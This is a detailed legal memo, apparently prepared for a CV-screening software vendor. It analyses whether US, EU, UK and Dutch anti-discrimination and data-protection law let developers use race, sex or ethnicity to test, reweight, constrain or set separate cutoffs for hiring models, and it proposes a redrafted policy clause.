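Under US law, developers may use race or sex to test a model. They can probably also use them to repair training data or to choose how to build the model, as long as the finished version scores everyone by the same rule. They may not use an applicant's own race or sex to decide whether that person gets an interview. Clause 3 of the sample policy lets engineers repair a model by setting separate cutoffs for each group or by retraining it with a fairness constraint. Federal law almost certainly forbids the separate cutoffs, and no court seems to have decided whether it allows the retraining.

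### Where race or sex enters the process

The later a protected attribute enters, the more a technique looks like treating a particular person differently.

| Technique | When engineers use sex | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | After the model has scored the test applicants | Lawful |
| Rebalancing or reweighting training data | Before training | Probably lawful, especially to correct errors in the records |
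| Fairness constraint | During training, but not when the model scores applicants | Disputed |
| Sex as an input | In every score | Unlawful |
| Separate cutoffs or adjusted scores | In every decision | Unlawful |

Testing leaves the model alone. Nobody gains or loses an interview because of the test, so nobody has a disparate-treatment claim over it.

Reweighting makes some past applicants count for more in training than others. A standard method comes from Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*. Suppose the training records cover 1,000 men, of whom managers approved 400, and 1,000 women, of whom they approved 280. The overall approval rate is 34%, so if approval had nothing to do with sex, each group would have 340 approvals and 660 rejections. Engineers divide the expected number by the actual one to get each record's weight:

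- approved women: 340 ÷ 280 = 1.21
- approved men: 340 ÷ 400 = 0.85
- rejected women: 660 ÷ 720 = 0.92
- rejected men: 660 ÷ 600 = 1.10

In the weighted records, 34% of each group has an approval. Rebalancing reaches a similar result by adding or removing records.

A fairness constraint leaves the records alone and adds the penalty described in the first section to the training calculation.

When sex is an input, the model can weigh the same fact differently for men and women. It might learn that a career gap predicts job performance only weakly for women, because many of their gaps were for parental leave, but more strongly for men.

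### Lowering the women's cutoff

Suppose everyone now needs 70 points, which 300 of the 1,000 men and 210 of the 1,000 women reach. Lowering the women's cutoff to 66 adds 90 women, so the model shortlists 300 of each sex and the impact ratio is 1.00. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 104 men also scored at least 66 but less than 70. The company would reject these men while interviewing women with the same scores.

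Employers would also have to interview 600 people instead of 510. If they can't, the company could set cutoffs of about 72 for men and 68 for women, which would select 255 of each. 45 men would then lose their interview places.

Section 703(l) of Title VII bars employers, when selecting applicants, from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoff scores for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore may not add four points to every woman's score or lower the cutoff for women by four.

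Congress added the section in 1991 to stop "race norming". During the 1980s, many state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and ranked them only against others in their own racial group, so two people at the same percentile could have very different raw scores. The lower cutoff for women likewise ranks people only against their own sex, because the 70th percentile is 70 points for men and 66 for women.

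Whether a CV score counts as a "test" is an open question. The applicant sits no exam, and Congress did not use the broader term "selection procedure", which federal guidelines have long applied to things like application forms. But the software scores and ranks applicants and applies a pass mark, which is the practice Congress was trying to regulate. Counsel should assume that section 703(l) applies. Even if it doesn't, Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment covers a rule that gives an interview to a woman with 68 points but not to a man with the same score.

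A company can't easily avoid this restriction by adopting a rule that looks neutral. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Chicago let the city's fire department treat nearly equal exam scores as ties, a practice called banding. But Judge Richard Posner wrote that banding would be forbidden race norming if an employer adopted it to make Black candidates' scores seem higher.

The rules are different for age and disability, which counsel has already advised the company to test for. Section 703(l) mentions neither. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age statute lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and the Americans with Disabilities Act bars claims of discrimination for not being disabled. A lower cutoff for applicants over 55 would therefore not breach the federal age statute, but some states, including New Jersey, protect younger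 workers too.

### Why accuracy does not justify using sex as an input

Sex being a useful predictor does not make it lawful for an employer to treat employees differently by sex, although engineers sometimes assume it does. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against a department that made female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but Title VII protects individuals, and many of the women would not outlive their male colleagues.

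A CV model with sex as an input has the same problem. If it deducts ten points from men for a career gap and two from women, a man with a gap loses eight more points than a woman would, because of his sex. That would be disparate treatment even if the deductions were accurate on average.

Deborah Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law leaves more room than this. She distinguishes using race to decide which other facts a model should rely on from treating race itself as a reason for or against a person, and argues that the first need not be disparate treatment. This is quite a good argument about fairness, since a model that ignores sex judges women's career gaps by a pattern that is mostly true of men. It is risky in court, because a man with a career gap could show that his score rises when "male" is changed to "female" on his record.

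Outside employment, the government has sometimes required or allowed companies to use protected attributes in decisions. The Justice Department's settlement with Meta required the company to use estimated race to adjust who sees housing ads. Lending law allows special-purpose credit programs, though the CFPB has now narrowed them.

### Ricci and the fear of being sued

An employer that finds a disparity may want to correct it because rejected women could sue. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits how far the fear of a lawsuit can justify a correction.

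In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to its firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. The city threw the results out, saying it would face a disparate-impact suit if it used them. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

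The Court held that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. New Haven's ratio was far below 80%, but that met only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The majority found that the exams were job related and that the city had not refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. It also reasoned that because section 703(l) bars employers from rescoring a test by race, an employer can't take the larger step of discarding the test for the same purpose without a strong basis in evidence.

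New Haven then promoted people on the exam results, and a Black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, sued over how heavily the city had weighted the written part. In 2011 the federal appeals court in New York let his claim proceed, so an employer can be sued both for discarding an exam's results and for using them.

In the release with a ratio of 0.70, the gap is 4.6 standard errors, which is good evidence that it is real but not evidence on either of the two questions that New Haven lost on. The company would have to show either that its model probably has little to do with job performance or that employers are refusing a comparable model with a smaller disparity. If it can show either, it has a better repair than a lower cutoff. A model that doesn't predict good work should be replaced for the sake of men as well as women.

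*Ricci* is more permissive about design. The Court said that Title VII doesn't stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. The firefighters had studied for months, some at considerable expense, for an exam whose rules they knew, whereas nobody has relied on an unreleased CV model like that. Retraining before release looks much more like designing an exam than like cancelling its results, as New Haven did. Rescoring the applicants for a vacancy because the first shortlist had too few women looks like cancelling the results.

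Older cases from the appeals court in New York go further. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), the county gave a police exam with 25 parts and then scored only nine, chosen partly to reduce the disadvantage to Black candidates. The court found no disparate treatment because the county scored every candidate on the same nine parts. After *Ricci*, the same court ruled in *Maraschiello v. Buffalo* (2013) that a city could replace a promotion exam as part of a general overhaul of its testing, even though the officer with the top score on the old exam lost his chance at promotion. *Hayden* is the closest thing to a precedent for retraining a model, but the county chose the nine parts after candidates had taken the exam, which a court today might find harder to accept.

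### Can the company call it affirmative action?

Title VII lets employers take some voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum reserved half the places in a training program at a Louisiana plant for Black workers. Black people made up 39% of the local workforce but under 2% of the plant's skilled craftworkers. The Supreme Court upheld the program because it was temporary, addressed a history of segregation and did not unnecessarily harm white workers' interests.

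*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this to sex. A California county agency promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. Women held none of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court allowed the agency to count Joyce's sex as one factor among several because the agency was correcting a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category.

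The sample company would struggle to rely on either case, even though the two-point gap between Joyce and Johnson resembles the four-point gap between the cutoffs of 66 and 70. The rulings cover an employer's plan for its own workforce, based on that workforce's makeup. A vendor sells one model to many employers, some of which already have plenty of women. A fixed lower cutoff also applies to every woman automatically, with no end date. An employer with almost no women among its electricians might still design its own plan, though it could no longer rely on the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which the agency has rescinded.

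The affirmative-action defence is less certain if the model's score is a "test". *Weber* and *Johnson* interpret Title VII's general ban on discrimination, and may not extend to section 703(l), which came later. The defence may survive, because the 1991 Act also preserves affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law". The question is unsettled, and few companies would want to pay to litigate it.

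### Harvard, Ames and the proxy memo

The Supreme Court has not overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*, but its recent decisions have made lawyers doubt how long those precedents will last. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, and on Title VI, which binds organisations that receive federal money. Neither directly governs a private software vendor, but both apply to a state university that buys the CV model.

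The Court's reasoning is likely to extend beyond admissions. The Court called admissions "zero-sum" because a benefit to some applicants comes at the expense of others, and the same is true of a shortlist that must stay at 510 names. Justice Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VI and Title VII use nearly identical words. An older statute, section 1981, bans race discrimination in private contracts, including employment. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Atlanta relied on it to block a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women.

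*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made it easier for men and white people to sue in parts of the country where appeals courts had required extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs had to show that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a straight woman, said that the agency had passed her over and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement. The man with 68 points now needs the same evidence as any other plaintiff, and clause 3 would provide most of it in writing.

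The Justice Department has also warned against some neutral criteria. In a memo of 29 July 2025 to organisations that receive federal funding, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, described "unlawful proxies" as neutral criteria that an organisation deliberately uses as substitutes for race or sex. Her examples included asking applicants about "lived experience" to favour some groups, and choosing where to recruit because of an area's racial make-up. The memo doesn't bind courts. It matters more to customers with federal grants or contracts, because a 2025 executive order told agencies to make them certify that they run no unlawful diversity programs, and a false certification can lead to triple damages.

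The memo probably covers an engineer who adds points for attending a women's college to raise women's selection rate. It is harder to apply to an engineer who deletes a penalty for career gaps, because deleting a criterion doesn't use anything as a proxy for sex. But the engineer may well have looked for that penalty because of its effect on women, and the memo's test depends on intent.

### Retraining with a constraint

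A model that never receives an applicant's sex can still favour one sex, because training can reach the required ratio in more than one way. Take the career-gap example, where the model shortlisted 33% of applicants without a gap and 3% of those with one. Retraining might produce either of these models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The penalty for career gaps disappears | The penalty stays, and CVs that mention women's colleges or women's sports teams gain points |
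| Men and women shortlisted, of 1,000 each | 255 and 255 | 255 and 255 |
| Men with a career gap | Gain: about 25 interviews instead of 3 | No gain |
| Women with a gap whose CVs lack those words | Gain | No gain |

Both models have a ratio of 1.00. Model A no longer uses a criterion that hurt women and some men, while Model B uses a learned proxy for sex to adjust scores.

Model B is a realistic danger. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) trained models with a fairness constraint that used sex only in training. In one example with invented hiring data, the model's only inputs were work experience and hair length. Hair length was irrelevant to the job, but the constrained model rewarded long hair because more women had it. That helped long-haired men and hurt some experienced women with short hair. Lipton and his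 coauthors argued that using the protected attribute openly would be more accurate and fairer within each group. This is awkward because the law favors the method that uses the attribute only in training.

A lawyer can't distinguish the two models from the ratio alone, so they should ask engineers which features gained or lost weight in retraining and which applicants got different results.

### Is choosing a model because of its effect discrimination?

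Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many race-aware design choices are not disparate treatment and so need no special justification. Developers choose a target variable, a data set, features and a training method, and different reasonable choices produce different shortlists, none of which is the natural starting point. On this view, applicants have no right to the first model the engineers happened to build, so the 45 men who would have done better under it have not lost anything they were entitled to.

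In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He accepts that a race-aware fairness constraint needs a legal defense, but concludes that both *Ricci* and section 703(l) leave room for it. He also recommends formally race-neutral methods that serve the same goal.

The opposing view is that a decision-maker who chooses a rule because of its racial effect has discriminated, even if the rule itself is neutral. Justice Alito took this position in 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. After openly discussing the school's racial make-up, the school board had dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for the top students at each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The appeals court upheld the policy partly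 because Asian American students still received more offers than their share of applications would predict. Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that this reasoning allows deliberate discrimination as long as it is not too severe.

Kim's argument also has to fit a simple case. Suppose a company's first model shortlisted 255 men and 255 women. Its managers wanted more men, so they retrained it until it shortlisted 300 men and 210 women, without using sex at the scoring stage. Almost anyone would call that sex discrimination, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying that women had no right to the first model. So the intent behind a design choice must sometimes matter, even when the rule is the same for everyone.

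The two cases differ in whether the first model was defective. If the company drops a career-gap penalty that does little to predict job performance, it has removed an obstacle it could not have justified, and it noticed the obstacle because it hurt women. If the first model was sound and the company accepts worse predictions purely to equalise the numbers, it comes close to the balancing that *Ricci* and the Harvard decision condemned. In the first section's constraint formula, a small λ that barely reduces accuracy is fairly easy to defend on Kim's view. A large one will probably need a justification the company doesn't have.

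Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang (2020) propose a legal argument for race-aware corrections in *Affirmative Algorithms*. They think courts are likely to treat these corrections as racial classifications, and look to the case law on government contracting, which lets public bodies use race to remedy discrimination they were responsible for. The size of the correction has to match the evidence of discrimination. In the training records above, managers approved 400 men and 280 women, a difference of 120. If a blind re-review of the old CVs finds that managers wrongly rejected 60 women, the company could correct those 60 records. The argument wouldn't cover the remaining 60, which might reflect real differences between the applicants.

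The Harvard decision arguably strengthened Ho and Xiang's approach, since remedying specific, identified past discrimination is one of the few purposes for which the Court still accepts government use of race. But the approach suits an employer better than a vendor like the sample company, whose customers' managers made the past rejections. An employer would also have to document its own past discrimination, which few general counsel would want to do.

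Kim, Bent, Ho and Xiang all wrote before the Harvard decision. Kim's position has held up best for the early stages of design, because it doesn't depend on an exception for affirmative action. For a fairness constraint, counsel can reasonably rely on both her argument and the design passage in *Ricci*, but should say that the advice is uncertain. The correction is safest where it fixes an identifiable error, such as a biased target or an irrelevant feature, and the company can then explain it without mentioning the ratio.

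### Colorado's law and the xAI lawsuit

The argument about intent nearly reached a court in 2026, in a case about the duty to prevent disparities. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined as AI use that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on a protected attribute, including race, sex, age and disability. Developers had to document how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done about it. A developer that found its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. Deployers needed a risk management program and yearly impact assessments.

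The definition excluded the use of AI in a company's own testing to identify or prevent discrimination. It also excluded the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Industry objected to the Colorado AI Act from the start. The governor and attorney general also had reservations, and the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 because it could not agree on changes (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. It brought six constitutional claims, including that the law was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and compelled speech. xAI described building a model as an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional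 violations in new AI bill*.

The federal government joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law (Levi and Ghaemmaghami 2026, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*). The Justice Department made two arguments, both based on equal protection.

The first argument was that Colorado compelled discrimination. The complaint argued that a company liable for unintended disparities will adjust its model by race and sex until they disappear, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). The worry is reasonable because a company can't know in advance which disparities a court would excuse, and a cautious one might remove them all. But the law covered only "unlawful" impact and required reasonable care, not equal results. A company could have complied by testing its model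 and dropping a penalty for career gaps that it couldn't justify.

If Colorado's duty to avoid unjustified disparities is unconstitutional because it tempts companies to count by race, the disparate-impact rule in Title VII has the same flaw, and so do the newer rules in California, Illinois and New Jersey. Justice Scalia wrote in *Ricci* that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is consistent with equal protection, but it has not yet done so.

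The second argument was that Colorado authorised discrimination through its exception for diversity. This is the stronger of the two, because the statute treated some race-conscious uses of AI as acceptable on account of their purpose. Colorado could have replied that the exception covered who enters a pool, such as by advertising jobs to more women, and not who is selected from it, though the wording was loose enough to leave this in doubt. It could also have replied that Title VII would still forbid a lower cutoff for women, whatever the state exempted. In any case, the legislature could have fixed the problem by deleting one line, and the rest of the law would have survived.

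No judge considered any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case and barred the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that motion within 28 days of the final rules. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repealed and replaced the 2024 law before it had applied. The bill's sponsor, who had also sponsored the original, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain that the new act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management program.

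| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes, with reasonable care | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Exception for diversity | Yes | No |
| Notice to applicants | Yes | Yes |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
| Start date | Never applied | 1 January 2027 |

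Colorado's replacement law confirms that developers and deployers may be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, divides fault between them according to their share of responsibility, and voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination. The sample company therefore couldn't agree to cover a Denver customer's liability for the customer's own discrimination, or have the customer cover the company's. If the company retrained its model to close a gap, it would probably have to notify the customer of a "material update", and both companies' records might then include the change.

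The lawsuit remains open, but the case record, updated on 16 November, shows nothing since April except a lawyer's withdrawal in October. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, notes that the replacement act removes many of the provisions at issue and may make some or all of the claims moot. The ban on enforcement ends only after a ruling on a motion that xAI may no longer have much reason to file, so it isn't clear when Colorado can start enforcing the new act.

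The state's rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another 12 months, and complained that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. In July, two months after the old law was repealed, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still named it, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

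Litigants can therefore raise both equal-protection arguments in future cases. The mortgage bankers already make a version of the first in their suit against New Jersey.

### What is left of clause 3

For releases sold in the United States, counsel would strike out the separate cutoffs and narrow the retraining:

> The company never gives the model an applicant's race or sex, or changes a score or cutoff because of either. If a release fails the tests in clause 2, engineers first look for the records, features or target that cause the gap, and change those that do not help predict good work. They may reweight training data to correct errors they have documented. They may use a fairness constraint only before release, with counsel's written approval, and if the new model predicts about as well as the old one and does not rely on stand-ins for race or sex. The company does not rescore the applicants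 for a vacancy because of the make-up of the shortlist.

The company should define "about as well" with a number before anyone retrains the model. It could require that the share of shortlisted applicants who can do the job, 80% in the first section's example, fall by no more than one percentage point. Under the redraft, some releases will continue to fail clause 2 because the gap comes from criteria that do predict good work. The company would then have to justify the gap, and the engineers should record what they tried.

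## Do EU and UK law let developers use protected attributes to correct a model?

Developers in the EU and the UK may use applicants' sex, and under strict conditions their ethnicity, to find and repair faults in a model. They can rarely use an applicant's own sex or ethnicity to decide whether to interview that person. US law reaches a similar result, but European law has long allowed limited preferences for under-represented groups. Counsel therefore has to ask whether the two repairs in clause 3, separate cutoffs and retraining with a constraint, count as preferences and, if so, whether they stay within those limits. Data-protection law adds a further obstacle to using ethnicity.

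### Four cases on positive action

Positive action covers measures that favour a disadvantaged group, from recruitment adverts aimed at women to quotas. EU directives allow but do not require member states to adopt such measures. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that only some national laws cover private companies. A vendor that sells in several countries therefore has different permissions in each. The Court of Justice set the limits of positive action in four cases about women in public-sector jobs.

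Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glissmann both worked for Bremen's parks department and were shortlisted for section manager. According to Brems (1995), in *Case Law*, management wanted Kalanke, but the staff committee objected and Glissmann received priority. A Bremen law favoured equally qualified women in grades where women held fewer than half the posts. In 1995 the European Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority".

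Two years later, the Court of Justice upheld a similar rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). Marschall, a teacher, had applied for a promotion, and the authority told him it planned to appoint a woman. The state's law also favoured equally qualified women, but according to Eurofound, an EU agency, it made an exception where reasons specific to a male candidate "tilt the balance in his favour". The Court accepted the rule because this exception, known as a saving clause, required an individual assessment of each candidate.

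In *Badeck* (2000), a case from the state of Hesse, the Court again allowed priority for equally qualified women, subject to individual assessment. It also accepted a rule that, in fields with too few women, a department holding interviews had to invite either at least as many qualified women as men or every qualified woman who applied. The Court reasoned that an interview gives a qualified woman a chance to compete but does not decide who gets the job.

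*Abrahamsson* (2000) limited how far positive action can override differences in qualifications. Swedish rules for certain university posts allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be chosen over a better-qualified man, unless the difference between them was very large. Gothenburg University appointed a woman as professor under these rules, and the Court held that EU law did not allow the rules.

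Under these cases, automatic preference is unlawful, and so is preference for a less qualified candidate. Preference between equally qualified candidates can be lawful if the preferred group is under-represented, national law permits it and someone considers each candidate's circumstances. The cases all concern sex, although the directives also allow positive action on grounds such as ethnicity, disability and age.

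### Separate cutoffs and the tie-break

The separate cutoffs in clause 3 break this rule because the software selects a woman with 66 points over a man with 69 without anyone looking at his circumstances. Accurate group averages would not excuse this. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data.

Engineers can object that a CV score is too imprecise for a few points to show who is better qualified. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might treat scores within a narrow range as equal and prefer the under-represented group only inside that range. Suppose the shortlist must stay at 510 names, and scores follow the bell curves from the previous section. The company first shortlists the 253 men and 172 women who score at least 72. It treats the 98 men and 81 women who score between 68 and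 72 as equals and prefers the women, so all 81 women and four of the men take the last 85 places. The shortlist has 257 men and 253 women, almost exactly what cutoffs of 72 for men and 68 for women would produce.

The tie-break therefore changes what the company has to prove much more than it changes the shortlist. The company needs evidence that applicants with 68 points do the job about as well as those with 72. Someone has to check the 98 men's applications for reasons that might favour them, and women have to be under-represented in that job at that employer. The vendor can supply evidence about the scores, but only the employer can review the applications and show that women are under-represented.

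*Badeck* offers the best argument for a more generous approach, because the model is used to allocate interviews rather than jobs. The argument is stronger if the employer adds 90 interviews for women, since every man who would have been on the original shortlist keeps his place, whereas on a fixed list some men lose their only chance to compete. Even then, the Court's formal answer on interviews refers to candidates with equal qualifications, so it may not cover a woman whose score is clearly lower.

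### The UK rules and the Cheshire police case

The UK's Equality Act 2010 has two provisions on positive action. Section 158 allows proportionate measures that help a disadvantaged or under-represented group, such as training courses or open days. It does not cover preferences in recruitment and promotion, which fall under section 159. That section lets an employer prefer a candidate from such a group if:

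- the candidate is as qualified as the person who loses out,
- the employer has no policy of treating the group more favourably in recruitment or promotion, and
- the preference is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or raise participation.

The ban on a general policy rules out clause 3 as drafted, because a written rule that lowers the women's cutoff whenever a release fails a test is a policy of treating women more favourably.

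In 2019, an employment tribunal found that Cheshire Police had directly discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who applied to become an officer in 2017 and passed the interview. The force had treated all 127 candidates who passed as equally qualified and given priority to those from under-represented groups. The tribunal did not believe that all 127 were equally qualified, and it considered the approach disproportionate. The decision does not bind other tribunals, but a company that treated the 179 people who scored between 68 and 72 points as equally qualified would face the same questions.

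Disability is an exception because, under the Equality Act, treating disabled people more favourably is not discrimination against people who are not disabled. An employer may therefore guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum requirements. It could also use software to apply a lower cutoff to disabled applicants without breaching the Act, but the software would need their health data.

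### When is a correction not a preference?

Retraining with a constraint uses sex to build the model but not to score anyone. Weerts and colleagues argue that lawyers too readily treat such corrections as positive action because they assume the uncorrected model was neutral. If the model was already treating women unfairly, fixing it stops discrimination without giving women an advantage.

Whether that argument works for the sample company depends on why the model shortlisted 300 men and 210 women. If past managers underrated women, replacing their decisions with better evidence of who did the job well does not favour women. The same is true of correcting a model that is less accurate for women, for example because its training data included too few of their CVs. Adding more may improve its accuracy for women without reducing it for men, in which case no man has grounds for complaint.

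If women in this pool are less often qualified, the argument fails. Weerts and colleagues show that forcing equal selection rates on groups with different qualification rates means treating people with similar prospects differently, a result they call "hidden quotas". A court could see the constraint as an automatic preference for less qualified candidates, which *Abrahamsson* rules out.

Engineers cannot tell from the training records alone which explanation is right, because biased and accurate approvals look the same there. This weakens the argument, since a company that wants equal numbers can always blame the data. The company should therefore need outside evidence, such as a blind re-review of old CVs or later performance records. Even with that evidence, a constraint may help the wrong people. If managers wrongly rejected 60 women and the constraint adds 45 women to the shortlist,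 nothing ensures that the 45 resemble the 60.

### The Breeze opinion

In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, considered a correction of this kind in a case about Breeze, a dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. Breeze shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. Its algorithm uses profile texts and past likes to estimate how likely two people are to match. The algorithm has no access to users' photos, and Breeze does not ask about ethnicity.

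de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, explain that some users had complained about a lack of ethnic diversity in their suggestions. Breeze suspected that its algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often, because most of its users were light-skinned and people tend to like others of their own ethnicity. It asked the Institute whether it could change the algorithm, and whether it could raise dark-skinned users' chances of a match.

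The Institute reasoned as follows:

1. A dating app is a service, so the Dutch Equal Treatment Act applies to it. Users remain free to choose whom they date.
2. The algorithm does not discriminate directly, because it has no data on ethnicity or skin colour.
3. It discriminates indirectly, because a neutral method puts dark-skinned users at a disadvantage.
4. Breeze offered no justification, so it must remove the effect or prevent it.
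5. Doing so is not positive discrimination, because it gives dark-skinned users a more equal position and not a privileged one.

The opinion lets a company raise a group's chances until the disadvantage disappears, but no further. The company does not have to meet the strict conditions for positive action to do this. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the developers are taking action to prevent the discrimination.

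The sample company should not rely too heavily on the Breeze opinion. The Institute's opinions are advisory. In this one, the Institute accepted Breeze's suspicion without statistics and never examined whether the algorithm could be justified. It also did not say how Breeze should make the change without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

One correction would be to stop the algorithm from exaggerating small differences in match rates. Suppose one user's profile leads to a match 20% of the time and another's 16%. An algorithm that always shows the likelier match will never show the second user, while one that shows profiles in proportion to those rates will show the second user 44% of the time. This correction applies the same rule to everyone, unlike a lower cutoff for women, which the Breeze opinion is hard to read as approving.

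The Institute has been stricter about preferences in hiring. In 2019 Eindhoven University of Technology temporarily reserved all its academic vacancies for women. The Institute found this too broad, and later approved a version limited to disciplines in which women held fewer than 35% of posts. Even that version seems to go further than *Abrahamsson* allows.

### Later decisions and Dutch guidance

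Later decisions have dealt more with the duty to correct than with the limits on correction. In its February 2025 opinion on Facebook's job adverts, the Institute found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to a CNN report by Dotto. In a 2023 case, a student said that exam-monitoring software had failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin. The university avoided liability by showing that she had been at no greater disadvantage than light-skinned students. No European court seems to have decided whether a correction to an algorithm was itself discrimination.

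*Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), guidance from the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, treats any variable or selection tool that refers explicitly to a protected group as direct discrimination, unless a statutory exception applies. Its example is a CV-matching tool that uses gender to mark women down, but the definition also seems to cover a cutoff that depends on gender. The guidance also says that an organisation may not use an algorithm if the organisation cannot remove an unjustified over-selection of protected groups.

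The guidance is based on *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) by Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology. She interviewed 14 people who work on algorithms in government and other organisations with an important public role. None of them used the constraint methods from the computer science literature, and several were reluctant to. Weerts prefers to find and fix the cause of a disparity. She accepts that improving accuracy or data quality clearly counts as preventing discrimination, but finds it hard to separate prevention from preferential treatment when the disparity reflects inequality in society.

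If women have less work experience in a field because employers there once shut them out, the records may be accurate and the gap still unjust. A constraint that corrects for the gap would then probably need a positive-action defence. The company can avoid this problem by dropping the experience requirement for jobs that do not need it, which also helps inexperienced men.

### Ethnicity data that the company must delete

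Data-protection law makes it even harder to set separate cutoffs for different ethnic groups. Under Article 4a of the AI Act, a company that uses ethnicity records for "bias detection and correction" must delete them afterwards.

Correcting a model during training fits this exception well. The company collects ethnicity data from a sample, finds the fault, retrains the model, checks it and deletes the records. The finished model then runs without using anyone's ethnicity. Separate cutoffs fit less well, because the software needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the company sells the model. They offset the bias in the scores each time without correcting it. A company could argue that offsetting is a form of correction, but it would then hold the data indefinitely under an exception designed for temporary use.

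In the UK, the equality-monitoring condition forbids using the data for decisions about a particular person, so it rules out separate cutoffs for different ethnic groups. Whether it allows retraining a model is less clear, because a regulator could read it as covering only measurement. Counsel can reasonably advise that the condition's aim of promoting equality includes acting on the results, but should record that this reading is untested.

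None of this applies to sex, where equality law is what stops the company from lowering the cutoff.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decisions use special category data, the company also needs explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

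A CV-screening vendor is probably making decisions under Article 22 if employers routinely reject everyone below its cutoff without reading their CVs. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 largely rules out the argument that the employers make the decisions instead. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

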